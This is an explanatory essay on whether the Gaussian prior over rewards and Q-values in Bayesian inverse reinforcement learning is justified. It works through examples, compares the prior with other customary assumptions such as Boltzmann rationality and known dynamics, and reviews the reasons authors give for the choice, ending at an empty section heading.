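# The Gaussian prior on rewards and Q-values in inverse reinforcement learning, and whether it is justified

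## What is assumed when a Gaussian prior is placed on rewards?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. Driving is a common example, described in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Nobody can write down exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, but there are plenty of recordings of people driving, and an algorithm can search for the weights that would make those people's choices sensible.

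Many reward functions fit the same recorded driving. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every way of driving equally good, so it is consistent with any recording. Bayesian IRL therefore keeps a probability distribution over reward functions instead of picking one. It starts from a prior, which expresses what the researcher believes before seeing any behaviour. The prior is very often Gaussian, a bell curve. It is hard to judge whether anything besides habit justifies that choice without knowing what other assumptions come with a "Gaussian prior" and which quantity the prior is on.

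### The decision problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same model of the world as ordinary reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. In each state, an agent picks an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a next state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. Papers differ on what the reward depends on. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) lets it depend on the state, the action and the next state. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007), which began the Bayesian branch of IRL, uses the state alone, because behaviour usually carries little information about a more detailed reward.

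A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one run, which is the first reward plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following a given policy. If the agent follows the best policy afterwards, the Q-value is called optimal and written Q⋆(s, a). The return can be random, but the Q-value is its average and is therefore fixed, just as the roll of a fair die is random but its average is 3.5. Someone can still be unsure of a Q-value, as they can be unsure of a die's average roll if they don't know whether the die is fair.

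The Bellman equation ties optimal Q-values to rewards:

Q⋆(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the expected value, over next states s′, of the largest Q⋆(s′, a′))

Computing optimal Q-values from rewards requires solving this equation, which is slow because Q⋆ appears on both sides. Computing the reward from Q⋆ takes only one subtraction. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) used this asymmetry to build a faster algorithm in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In a discounted problem, reward functions and optimal Q-functions also correspond one to one, as Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A prior on rewards therefore determines a prior on optimal Q-values.

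### From behaviour to a posterior

In IRL the researcher knows the decision process except for the reward (and sometimes the transition probabilities), and has a record of which actions an expert took in which states. To learn from the record, the researcher needs a model of how the expert chooses. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / (the sum of exp(β Q⋆(s, a′)) over all actions a′)

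Under Boltzmann rationality, the rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the modelled expert picks better actions. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows the expert almost always takes the best action. Only the differences between Q-values matter, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Most authors fix β in advance, but Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, give it a gamma prior. Qiao and Beling, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, start from a stricter model than Boltzmann rationality, in which an observed action has probability 1 if it is optimal under the reward and 0 otherwise.

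Multiplying the probabilities of all the observed choices gives the likelihood, p(D | R), where D stands for the demonstrations. Bayes' rule then combines it with the prior:

p(R | D) = p(D | R) p(R) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over reward functions given the demonstrations. The full probability of the demonstrations also includes the probability of each transition between states, but these factors don't depend on the reward, so they cancel from the numerator and denominator.

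The posterior rarely has a formula, so researchers draw samples from it, approximate it with a simpler distribution, or use only the MAP estimate, the single reward function with the highest posterior density. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the posterior mean, arguing that the posterior typically has several peaks and that one peak represents it badly. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) relays the concern that the mean can be a reward function whose best policy contradicts the expert's behaviour. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that most earlier IRL algorithms fit into a MAP framework, each with its own choice of prior and likelihood, so a researcher who never mentions a prior may well have used one.

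### Two actions and ten choices

A small example shows what the prior does. An expert chooses between two actions, A and B, in a single state. The episode ends after each choice, so each action's Q-value is its reward. The rewards r(A) and r(B) have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and β is 1. The expert picks A in eight of ten choices.

Only the difference d = r(A) − r(B) affects behaviour. Variances of independent quantities add, so the prior on d is N(0, 2). The Boltzmann formula reduces to

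P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

and the logarithm of the likelihood of eight As and two Bs is 8d − 10 ln(1 + exp(d)). Without a prior, the best-fitting d is the one where the slope of this expression is zero:

8 − 10 / (1 + exp(−d)) = 0

That happens when P(A) is exactly 0.8, which gives d = ln 4, about 1.39. This is the maximum-likelihood value.

The prior adds its own logarithm, which is −d²/4 plus a constant, and the slope of that is −d/2. The MAP value therefore solves

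8 − 10 / (1 + exp(−d)) − d/2 = 0

The equation has no neat solution, but trial and error gives d ≈ 1.08. At that value, the expected number of A choices under the model is about 7.46 in ten. The upward pull from the data (the shortfall) and the downward pull from the prior (d/2) are then both 0.54, so they balance. The rewards are 0.54 for A and −0.54 for B. They are centred on zero only because of the prior, since the choices give no information about the overall level of the rewards.

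Now suppose the expert picks A 80 times in 100. The maximum-likelihood value is still 1.39, and the MAP equation becomes

80 − 100 / (1 + exp(−d)) − d/2 = 0

which gives d ≈ 1.34. The prior's term is the same as before while the data's term is ten times as large. With ten choices the prior took 22% off the estimated difference, and with a hundred it takes 3%.

### Shape, independence and scale

"Independent N(0, 1) priors on the rewards" is a short phrase that contains three separate assumptions.

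A Gaussian prior assumes that rewards follow a bell-shaped distribution, which is symmetric, has a single peak, and gives very little probability to extreme values. Under N(0, 1), the probability that a reward is more than 4 from zero is about 1 in 16,000. Under a Laplacian with the same variance, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, it is about 1 in 290.

Independence means that learning the reward of one state or action gives no information about any other reward. This assumption is separate from the Gaussian shape. Ramachandran and Amir list uniform, Gaussian, Laplacian and Beta priors, all applied to each state independently. For adventure games, they use a non-Gaussian prior that links neighbouring states. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014) uses a Gaussian prior with a full covariance matrix, which allows any two rewards to be correlated.

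Scale is how large the rewards are likely to be. It is meaningful only relative to β, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. It can vary widely between tasks. In their 2026 work, Bajgar and colleagues set the prior standard deviation to 50 for a lunar-landing game, 1 for a highway-driving simulator and 0.5 for Atari games, to roughly match the size of the rewards in each. Training then adjusted the first two values. The mean is also a choice, though a less contentious one. Many authors use zero, while the same team uses −1 in gridworlds, small maps of squares that an agent walks across, where it can represent a penalty for each step.

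The two-action example makes it possible to change these one at a time, starting from the MAP difference of 1.08 after ten choices:

| Prior on the two rewards | What changed | MAP difference |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian, variance 1 | nothing | 1.08 |
| Independent Laplacian, variance 1 | shape | 0.66 |
| Gaussian, variance 1, correlation 0.5 | independence | 0.90 |
| Independent Gaussian, variance 4 | scale | 1.29 |

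In the Laplacian row, the prior pulls a difference of about 1 towards zero harder than the Gaussian does, even though the Laplacian gives large rewards more probability. The Laplacian's pull has the same strength at every distance from zero, while the Gaussian's starts at nothing and grows with distance, so the Gaussian pulls harder at large differences.

In the correlation row, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance of d from 2 to 1. Independent rewards with half the original variance have the same effect, so they also give 0.90. Nobody could tell from the estimated difference alone which assumption had produced it. A defence of "the Gaussian prior" may support only one of its three assumptions, which are shape, independence and variance. An argument that rewards are bell-shaped doesn't show that they are independent, and neither shape nor independence determines the variance.

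### Which quantity is Gaussian?

It can also be unclear what the Gaussian prior is placed on. In the simplest case, it is placed on the reward of each state separately, as in Ramachandran and Amir's list and in the gridworlds of the 2026 paper.

Many authors instead write the reward as a weighted sum of features of the state, such as speed or distance from the kerb, and put the prior on the weights. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) does this, mentioning uniform, Gaussian and Beta priors and using the uniform one. A Gaussian prior on the weights implies a Gaussian prior on the rewards, because a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian quantities is Gaussian, but it doesn't imply that the rewards of different states are independent. If the weights are independent with variance σ², the covariance between the rewards of two states is σ² times the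 dot product of their feature vectors, so states with similar features get similar rewards. States with larger feature vectors also get a wider prior.

A third option is to put the prior directly on the reward function, without using weights. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also distinguishes between a prior on a reward function's parameters and a prior on the function itself. The usual tool is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. A second function, the kernel, gives the covariance between any two points. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun use a kernel in which the covariance falls as two states' features move apart, with one parameter for the overall variance and one for the relevance of each feature. Their algorithm learns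 all of these parameters from the demonstrations, so the prior stays Gaussian while the data help set its scale and dependence. Qiao and Beling, in the Gaussian-process half of their paper, correlate rewards across states but treat the rewards of different actions as independent.

These three are all priors on rewards, so a reason for one has at least some bearing on the others. The case of Q-values is harder. The 2024 algorithm of Bajgar and colleagues searches among Q-values, so it needs a prior density for them, which it derives from the prior on rewards. It converts each candidate set of Q-values into rewards with the Bellman equation, evaluates the reward prior there, and multiplies by a correction factor for the change of variables.

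*Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) assumes that the random return from each action in each state has a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The paper deals with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent sees its own rewards and has to decide how much to explore. The normal distribution describes how much returns vary from run to run. It isn't a prior, because that variation would remain even if the agent knew everything. The prior is on the mean and the precision (one over the variance) of the return, as Vlassis, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues also explain in their account of the method. The mean is the Q-value. The mean and precision have a joint normal-gamma prior, and averaging out the unknown precision gives the Q-value a Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The paper therefore doesn't place a Gaussian prior on Q-values, even though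 it looks like the natural citation for one.

Gaussian noise can also be mistaken for a Gaussian prior on rewards. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) describes Bayesian IRL with a Gaussian process for the reward and, separately, Gaussian noise on observations of that reward. The noise is part of the likelihood, so someone could accept it and reject the prior, or the reverse.

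In deep reinforcement learning, "Gaussian prior" often refers to a prior on the weights of a neural network. *Priors Matter* (2025) compares the hidden-layer weights of trained Q-value networks with a normal and a Laplace distribution, and finds that the Laplace fits much better. It presents this as evidence that the usual Gaussian prior on the weights is wrong. But a Gaussian prior on a nonlinear network's weights doesn't generally produce a Gaussian distribution over its outputs, and the finding doesn't show how rewards are distributed.

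A Gaussian can also serve only to generate test problems. For their main experiment, Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision processes with independent Gaussian rewards, then ran the inference with a uniform prior. The results of that experiment don't show that a Gaussian prior works, because the algorithm didn't use one.

The variational family is the last object, and probably the easiest to mistake for a prior. Variational inference replaces the true posterior with the closest member of a set of simple distributions, very often Gaussians. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use both a Gaussian-process prior on the reward, with mean zero and unit variance, and a Gaussian approximation to the posterior. The variational family restricts only the form of the approximate posterior, so a researcher with more computing time could drop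 it without changing the prior, which states what is assumed about rewards before seeing any data.

Bajgar and colleagues (2026) place a Gaussian prior on rewards and use a Gaussian variational family for optimal Q-values. They checked the family in a gridworld of nine squares by comparing it with samples from the true posterior. They found that with a Gaussian prior the posterior stays reasonably close to Gaussian, although several of the reward posteriors were visibly skewed. This is a fair defence of the approximation. It could be mistaken for a reason to choose a Gaussian prior, but it can't be one because the comparison assumed that prior.

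## Which assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning are customary rather than justified?

Besides the Gaussian prior, a typical Bayesian IRL study makes assumptions about how the expert chooses, how the environment works and what the reward may depend on. Most of these also began as conveniences, but researchers have since derived some from more basic premises and worked out what happens when others are false. They are therefore a useful standard for judging the prior.

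### Where Boltzmann rationality comes from

Boltzmann rationality has the best theoretical support of these assumptions because several separate arguments lead to its exponential formula, but none of them shows that people choose this way.

One argument starts from a choice axiom that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this axiom, every option has some chance of being picked, and the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. If someone picks tea twice as often as coffee, adding juice to the menu leaves that ratio at two to one. Take one option as a reference and let v(a) be the odds of a against it. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the probability of a is v(a) divided by the sum of v over all options.

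The Boltzmann formula follows with one more assumption, that the odds of a against b depend only on the difference between their Q-values, through some function f. The odds of a against c are the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c, so f(x + y) = f(x) × f(y). The only continuous positive functions with this property are exponentials, f(x) = exp(βx).

Luce's axiom fails when options resemble each other. Suppose someone drives to work half the time and takes a red bus the other half, and the bus company then paints half its buses blue. If red and blue buses count as separate options, the axiom implies that this person now takes a bus two thirds of the time. A researcher who splits "steer left" into several nearly identical actions creates the same problem in IRL.

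Random utility models, which economists use to describe choices between products or travel routes, provide another argument for the Boltzmann formula. In these models, the expert always takes the action that looks best, but misjudges each Q-value by a random error ε(a). The errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve in which the probability of an error below x is exp(−exp(−βx)). Then exp(−β(Q⋆(a) + ε(a))) is distributed like the waiting time for an alarm clock that goes off at random at an average rate of exp(βQ⋆(a)). The action that looks best is the one whose clock goes off first. The probability that a given action's clock goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the Boltzmann formula.

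Gumbel errors are usually chosen because they lead to the simple Boltzmann formula, but Gaussian errors would be at least as natural. With two actions and a suitable scale, Gaussian errors give choice probabilities within 0.01 of the Boltzmann ones, so the two would be hard to tell apart using ordinary data. The difference matters for large mistakes. If β is 1 and one action is better by 10, the Boltzmann expert picks the worse one about once in 22,000 choices, while the matching expert with Gaussian errors does so about once in 500 million. A single such mistake in the recorded choices would therefore move the estimate much further under Gaussian errors.

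The argument from maximum causal entropy, which Gleave and Toyer set out in detail, is about the researcher's uncertainty instead of the expert's mistakes. The researcher measures the average discounted total of each feature in the demonstrations, such as time spent speeding, and considers only policies that reproduce those totals. Among these, the researcher picks the policy whose actions are as random as possible given what the agent knows at each step. Enforcing the match introduces one penalty weight per feature, and these turn out to be the weights of a linear reward function. For a single decision, this amounts to maximising

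(the expected Q-value) + (1/β) × (the entropy of the action probabilities)

and setting the slope to zero gives ln p(a) = βQ(a) plus a constant, which is again the Boltzmann formula.

With more than one step, the Q-values in that formula are no longer the optimal ones. Their Bellman equation replaces the ordinary maximum with a "soft" maximum, (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ), which is larger when there are several good actions. With β at 1, a state with two actions worth 0 each has an optimal value of 0 but a soft value of ln 2, about 0.69. The two models therefore describe different experts, although *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) treats them as equivalent.

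Gleave and Toyer justify maximising entropy on the grounds that it minimises the expected log loss when an adversary picks the true distribution from those that fit the data. This is a good reason to predict cautiously, but it isn't evidence about how people decide. Skalse and Abate (2024) offer a more psychological defence in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A traveller who sometimes misses connections may prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with changes, and the entropy term roughly captures this preference for plans that survive mistakes.

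### When the expert chooses differently

The earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) worked out exactly which errors in the behaviour model are harmless. It considers an algorithm with unlimited data that assumes one rule for how the expert turns rewards into behaviour, when the expert actually follows another. The algorithm chooses some reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed rule. Skalse and Abate judge this learned reward by two standards. The weaker requires it to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

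Under the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model is robust to any expert policy that gives every action a nonzero probability and always makes the best action the most likely. Under the stronger standard, it is robust only to a wrong β, and the maximum causal entropy model is robust only to a wrong weight on the entropy. A model that assumes a perfectly optimal expert is not robust to any error under either standard.

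For example, suppose three actions have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the expert picks them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time, perhaps because the second is easy to overlook. With β at 1, the Boltzmann model assigns the third action a reward ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than the second's. It still ranks the best action first, which is enough for copying the expert but not for learning what the expert values or choosing a fallback when the best action is unavailable.

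Simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) suggest that the damage can be serious in practice. On random decision problems and in a driving simulation, inference was much worse when it assumed Boltzmann rationality than when it used the simulated person's actual form of irrationality. Getting the type of irrationality right, such as short-sightedness, was enough in many cases, even with the wrong parameter.

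It is tempting to learn the type of irrationality from the data as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why that can't work without further assumptions. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into actions. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is free, because one can always posit a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. A simplicity prior doesn't help, since some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

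- The person values nothing, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact did, and greedily collects it.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they did, and tries to get as little reward as possible.

A sensible account of someone's preferences and biases is more complex than any of these. It also has a counterpart of about the same complexity, in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner seeks the worst outcome. Part of the argument is only semi-formal because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, but the argument holds for any language that can express these basic operations briefly.

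A Gaussian prior with mean zero can't favor a reward function over its negative, because it gives both the same density, as does any other prior symmetric about zero. Bayesian IRL rules out the negative by assuming that β is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they can't come from observation alone.

### A known, constant β

Researchers usually fix β because only its product with the scale of the rewards affects behaviour. Skalse and Abate's stronger standard supports this when data are unlimited, since a wrong constant then leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This isn't guaranteed with limited data, and Bajgar and colleagues (2026) tested their own method with wrong values of β.

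Assuming that β is constant is harder to defend than assuming any particular value for it. People presumably make more mistakes in heavy traffic than on an empty road, so β should differ between those states. The best action is still the most likely one in every state, so the learned reward has the right optimal policies, but it can get the full ranking of policies wrong. An algorithm that assumes a constant β would attribute mistakes in heavy traffic to indifference about what happens there.

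### Known dynamics and discount factor

A researcher who wrote a simulator's dynamics can reasonably claim to know them. When the expert is human, the relevant dynamics are the ones the expert believes in. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, and found that they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways.

The discount factor has weaker support. Skalse and Abate say that researchers choose it somewhat arbitrarily, and they cite a large behavioural literature in which people discount hyperbolically (steeply at first, then more gently) rather than by a constant factor.

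By either of the 2022 standards, which require exact agreement, none of the standard behaviour models is robust to even a small error in the dynamics or the discount factor. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measured how far the learned reward is from the true one, and concluded that very mild errors can have very large effects. On their scale, 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 is the maximum distance. It is impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 if there is any error in the dynamics or the discount factor, however small.

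The cause is potential shaping, a kind of change to the reward that can't be detected from behaviour. Suppose the assumed discount factor is 0.9. Adding 900 to the reward for entering some state and subtracting 1,000 for leaving it one step later doesn't change the total discounted reward, because the 1,000 is worth 900 at the time of entry. The algorithm therefore can't determine whether the true reward includes these amounts. But if the actual discount factor is 0.91, the 1,000 is worth 910, and each visit reduces the total by 10. When the other rewards are around 1, that is enough to make an agent avoid the state.

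The example needs rewards of about 1,000, which a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 practically rules out. A Bayesian estimate is therefore safer than the theorem suggests, but the safety comes from the prior and depends on its scale.

Skalse and Abate also prove that for any continuous behaviour model, an arbitrarily small change in the expert's policy can cause a large error. Their proof uses reward functions that are almost zero everywhere, which they consider unlikely in practice. A zero-mean Gaussian prior has its highest density at zero, but with many independent states, very little of its probability lies near zero.

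Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They do prove one bad result: for any dataset with continuous actions, there is an expert almost identical to the assumed one for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. But this expert is contrived, since it differs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset. Their main theorem assumes that the logarithm of each choice probability curves downward in the reward parameters by at least some constant c. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the true and assumed behaviour. For a wrong discount factor, that divergence is in turn at most

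2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in γ) / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and actual discount factors. With four actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the bound is about 8.9. A model that gave all four actions equal probability could never diverge from the expert by more than ln 4, or 1.39, so in this case the bound says almost nothing.

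Their experiments are more persuasive. In three gridworlds, simulated experts either underestimated the chance of slipping in the wrong direction or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, some simulated experts misjudged the engine and others hadn't finished learning the game. In every case, the error in the reward grew gradually with the error in the behaviour model. The reward error also shrank steadily as the model moved from near-optimal play towards the play of the ten people.

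But each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, and the theorem assumes that a single reward fits best. Skalse and Abate object to that assumption and to the curvature condition, which they find opaque. IRL with a separate reward for every state is closer to the setting they consider, where many rewards fit equally well. A Gaussian prior would give the log posterior some of the curvature that the data don't provide, but Hong and colleagues use maximum likelihood and prove nothing about priors.

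### What the reward may depend on

Inverse reinforcement learning customarily assumes a fixed Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and doesn't change over time. The assumption is made for convenience, because the usual form of the Bellman equation needs it. But preferences change, and some goals, such as avoiding risk, can't be expressed as a reward of this kind.

In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay allow a different reward at every time step. This makes the reward much more ambiguous, because for any behaviour one can freely choose the soft value of every state at every step and still find rewards that fit. They choose the rewards that change least often. Their algorithm finds these exactly in polynomial time, working backwards from the end and extending each stretch of constant reward as far as the behaviour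 allows. They criticise an earlier approach, which modelled changes in reward as a Gaussian random walk, as restrictive.

Letting the reward depend only on the state reduces overfitting, as Ramachandran and Amir argued, but it means the reward can't penalize actions for the effort or fuel they use. If two actions in a state lead to the same next state, a state-only reward gives them equal Q-values, so the Boltzmann model predicts an even split between them, no matter how much data shows an 80–20 split.

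Dropping the next state from the reward is safer. Skalse and Abate show that averaging any reward over next states gives a reward that depends only on the state and action and has the same optimal Q-values. The average is correct only for the dynamics used to compute it, so it may be wrong in a new environment.

Assuming that the reward is linear in given features leaves fewer numbers to estimate. It also makes imitation simple, since two policies with the same expected feature totals earn the same return whatever the weights are. The weakness is that the given features may leave out some that are relevant. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimising a reward with such omissions can, under certain conditions, lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes.

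Shehab and colleagues learn the features too. They arrange the rewards in a table with one column per time step and look for the table with the lowest rank, meaning the one that combines the fewest features. Minimising rank is hard, so they minimise the sum of the table's singular values instead.

### What the demonstrations tell us

The likelihood treats the expert's choices as independent once the Q-values are known. This holds if the expert has a fixed policy and decides afresh each time, but not if the expert has habits. In the two-action example above, ten choices gave a MAP difference of 1.08 and a hundred choices in the same proportions gave 1.34. If the hundred were ten decisions, each repeated ten times out of habit, 1.08 would be the right answer, and the posterior computed from a hundred independent choices would be far too narrow. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated suboptimal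 actions cause errors in inference under noisy rationality. Including the expert's history in the state can fix this in principle, but it makes the problem much larger.

A related assumption is that the demonstrator is close to optimal. Boltzmann rationality allows for poor performance through a low β, but it treats mistakes as random, with worse ones less likely. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses no behaviour model. Instead, it takes a declared upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. The method keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits, so adding demonstrators can only shrink the set.

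Kim and colleagues prove that the surviving rewards are nearly right if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small declared shortfall. The surviving rewards can also be nearly right when no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided the demonstrators vary enough that every badly wrong reward would make at least one of them look worse than declared. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which their error bound is arbitrarily small while the error of maximum-entropy IRL, with a separate β for each demonstrator, stays above a fixed constant. Maximum likelihood tends to assign high reward to whatever people do often, including their frequent mistakes.

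The method can exclude the true reward, though, if its limits are too strict. It also doesn't rule out a reward that is the same everywhere. Choosing among the remaining rewards therefore requires another criterion, and Shehab and colleagues observe that there is no consensus on how to choose.

### How the prior compares

| Assumption | Support | Known consequence when false |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | Luce's axiom, Gumbel errors, or maximum entropy for a single decision | Optimal policies stay right if the best action is always likeliest; the ranking of others may not |
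| Known, constant β | Convenience | A wrong constant preserves the ranking with unlimited data; a β that varies by state may not |
| Known dynamics and discount | Sound for simulated dynamics; the discount is often arbitrary | Small errors can cause large errors in the reward |
| Fixed Markov reward | Simplifies the Bellman equation | Misses changing preferences and some attitudes to risk |
| State-only reward | Less overfitting | Can't represent costs of actions |
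| Linear in given features | Fewer unknowns | A missing feature can lead to very bad policies |
| Independent choices | Follows from a fixed policy | Habits count as fresh evidence |
| Near-optimal demonstrator | Plausible for skilled experts | Frequent mistakes look like preferences |

The theory of misspecification covers the prior on rewards in much less detail than the behaviour model. In 2022, Skalse and Abate proved exact theorems about behaviour models but only sketched the case of a known prior. If the true reward almost certainly belongs to some set, such as rewards that are zero in most states, and the algorithm favours that set, then a behaviour model only has to be robust for rewards in that set. They left more specific claims to future work.

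Skalse and Abate add in their long 2024 paper that, for exact recovery, it doesn't matter how an algorithm chooses among the rewards that fit the behaviour. If two materially different rewards produce the same behaviour, the algorithm will select one, and the other could be the true reward. This result requires the algorithm to succeed for every possible true reward. A Bayesian would ask how well it does on average over rewards drawn from the prior, and on this they offer only preliminary results. Neither they nor Hong and colleagues compare a Gaussian prior with one of another shape, or an independent prior with a correlated one.

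## Who uses a Gaussian prior, and what reasons do they give?

IRL researchers usually introduce their prior in a sentence or two. Of twelve works from 2007 to 2026 that use or recommend a Gaussian prior on rewards, four cite simplicity or easier computation, and another four give no reason for choosing a Gaussian where they introduce it. The other reasons given are beliefs about the rewards, regularisation, and smoothness across similar states.

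### Beliefs about the rewards

In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir suggested different priors for different kinds of problem. They suggest a uniform prior for someone who is "completely agnostic" about the rewards. They prefer a Gaussian or a Laplacian if most states have negligible rewards, which they think is true of many real problems. For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, they suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range.

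They also appeal to the principle of maximum entropy, but only to justify treating rewards as independent and identically distributed when nothing else is known. They don't use it to argue for a Gaussian prior, so it would be wrong to cite them for that.

Their point about negligible rewards supports the Laplacian better than the Gaussian. Under a Gaussian, about 8% of states have a reward within a tenth of a standard deviation of zero, compared with 13% under a Laplacian of the same variance. Neither describes a maze in which 95% of the squares have a reward of exactly zero. The Beta density they print has a similar problem, because it is symmetric and so makes high rewards as common as low ones.

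Qiao and Beling (2011) call their Gaussian prior "a subjective distribution". Its mean is what the learner believes about the rewards, and its covariance expresses how confident the learner is. This description is reasonable, but it would apply equally well to a prior of any other shape.

In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014) infer rewards from the strategies of two opposing players. They choose a Gaussian prior as a straightforward way to represent uncertainty around a "nominal" reward function. This suits a researcher who has a best guess, considers errors in either direction equally likely, and thinks large errors are rare. It is less convincing for the usual zero-mean prior, because zero is often a placeholder and not anyone's best guess. In their simulated soccer game, the prior's covariance seemed to matter more than its mean,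 which represents the nominal reward function.

### Turning IRL into a quadratic programme

Lin and colleagues call tractability an "added benefit" when they define the prior, but it is the only reason their introduction gives for preferring a Gaussian. Tractability is one of the main results of Qiao and Beling's paper, and their method demonstrates it.

Suppose the researcher knows which action the expert takes in every state, and the reward depends only on the state. Let r be the list of rewards, P_π the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and P_a the same matrix for some other action a. The expected return from each state under the expert's policy is

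V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The expert's action is at least as good as action a if it leads, on average, to states that are at least as valuable:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

The researcher knows everything in this expression except r, so the inequalities are linear in the rewards. Qiao and Beling's likelihood is 1 if they all hold and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the prior by this likelihood cuts off the part of the Gaussian that contradicts the expert's behaviour and only rescales the rest. The posterior is therefore a truncated Gaussian.

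The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a constant minus a quadratic function. If the prior has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, finding the MAP estimate means minimising

½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

subject to the inequalities above. This is a convex quadratic programme, which has a bowl-shaped objective and a region with flat sides. Standard software solves such problems efficiently, and it can't get stuck in a local minimum because any local minimum is also the global one.

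For example, suppose an expert can move freely between two states, with γ = 0.9. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there, so all the inequalities reduce to r₂ ≥ r₁. If the prior means are 1 for state 1 and 0 for state 2, with independent variances of 1, the means are inconsistent with this behaviour, and the nearest consistent point is 0.5 for both states. If the researcher is more confident about state 2 and gives its reward a variance of 0.25, the estimate becomes 0.2 for both, because the less certain reward moves four times as far as the other.

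Both estimates make the two states equally good, so under either one the expert has no reason to prefer state 2. A similar tie occurs whenever the prior mean contradicts the behaviour, because the permitted point nearest the mean is on the edge of the region, where some other action is exactly as good as the expert's.

A zero-mean prior causes a worse problem, because a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities and is therefore the MAP estimate whatever the expert does. Qiao and Beling write the inequalities in their programme as strict, which excludes zero, but then no MAP estimate exists, because shrinking any permitted reward function towards zero always increases its posterior density. Their method therefore needs a prior mean that contains information about how the states differ.

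The problem would be just as tractable with independent Laplacian priors as with Gaussian ones, because the researcher would minimise a weighted sum of absolute differences, which is a linear programme. The Gaussian's advantage is that it gives a unique answer. In the example with equal variances, all pairs of equal rewards from 0 to 1 are equally probable under a Laplacian prior, while the Gaussian gives 0.5 for both rewards.

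The convenience of a Gaussian prior also depends on the likelihood. Choi and Kim prove that optimal Q-values are convex functions of the rewards. Under Boltzmann rationality, the log-likelihood is then a difference between convex functions, which can have several peaks, and adding a Gaussian prior doesn't generally remove them. Choi and Kim accept that their gradient method may find only a local optimum. Qiao and Beling's Gaussian-process method also allows for noisy choices, but its optimization problem is still convex because it holds the expert's observed policy fixed when computing Q-values, which makes them linear in the rewards.

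### The prior as a penalty

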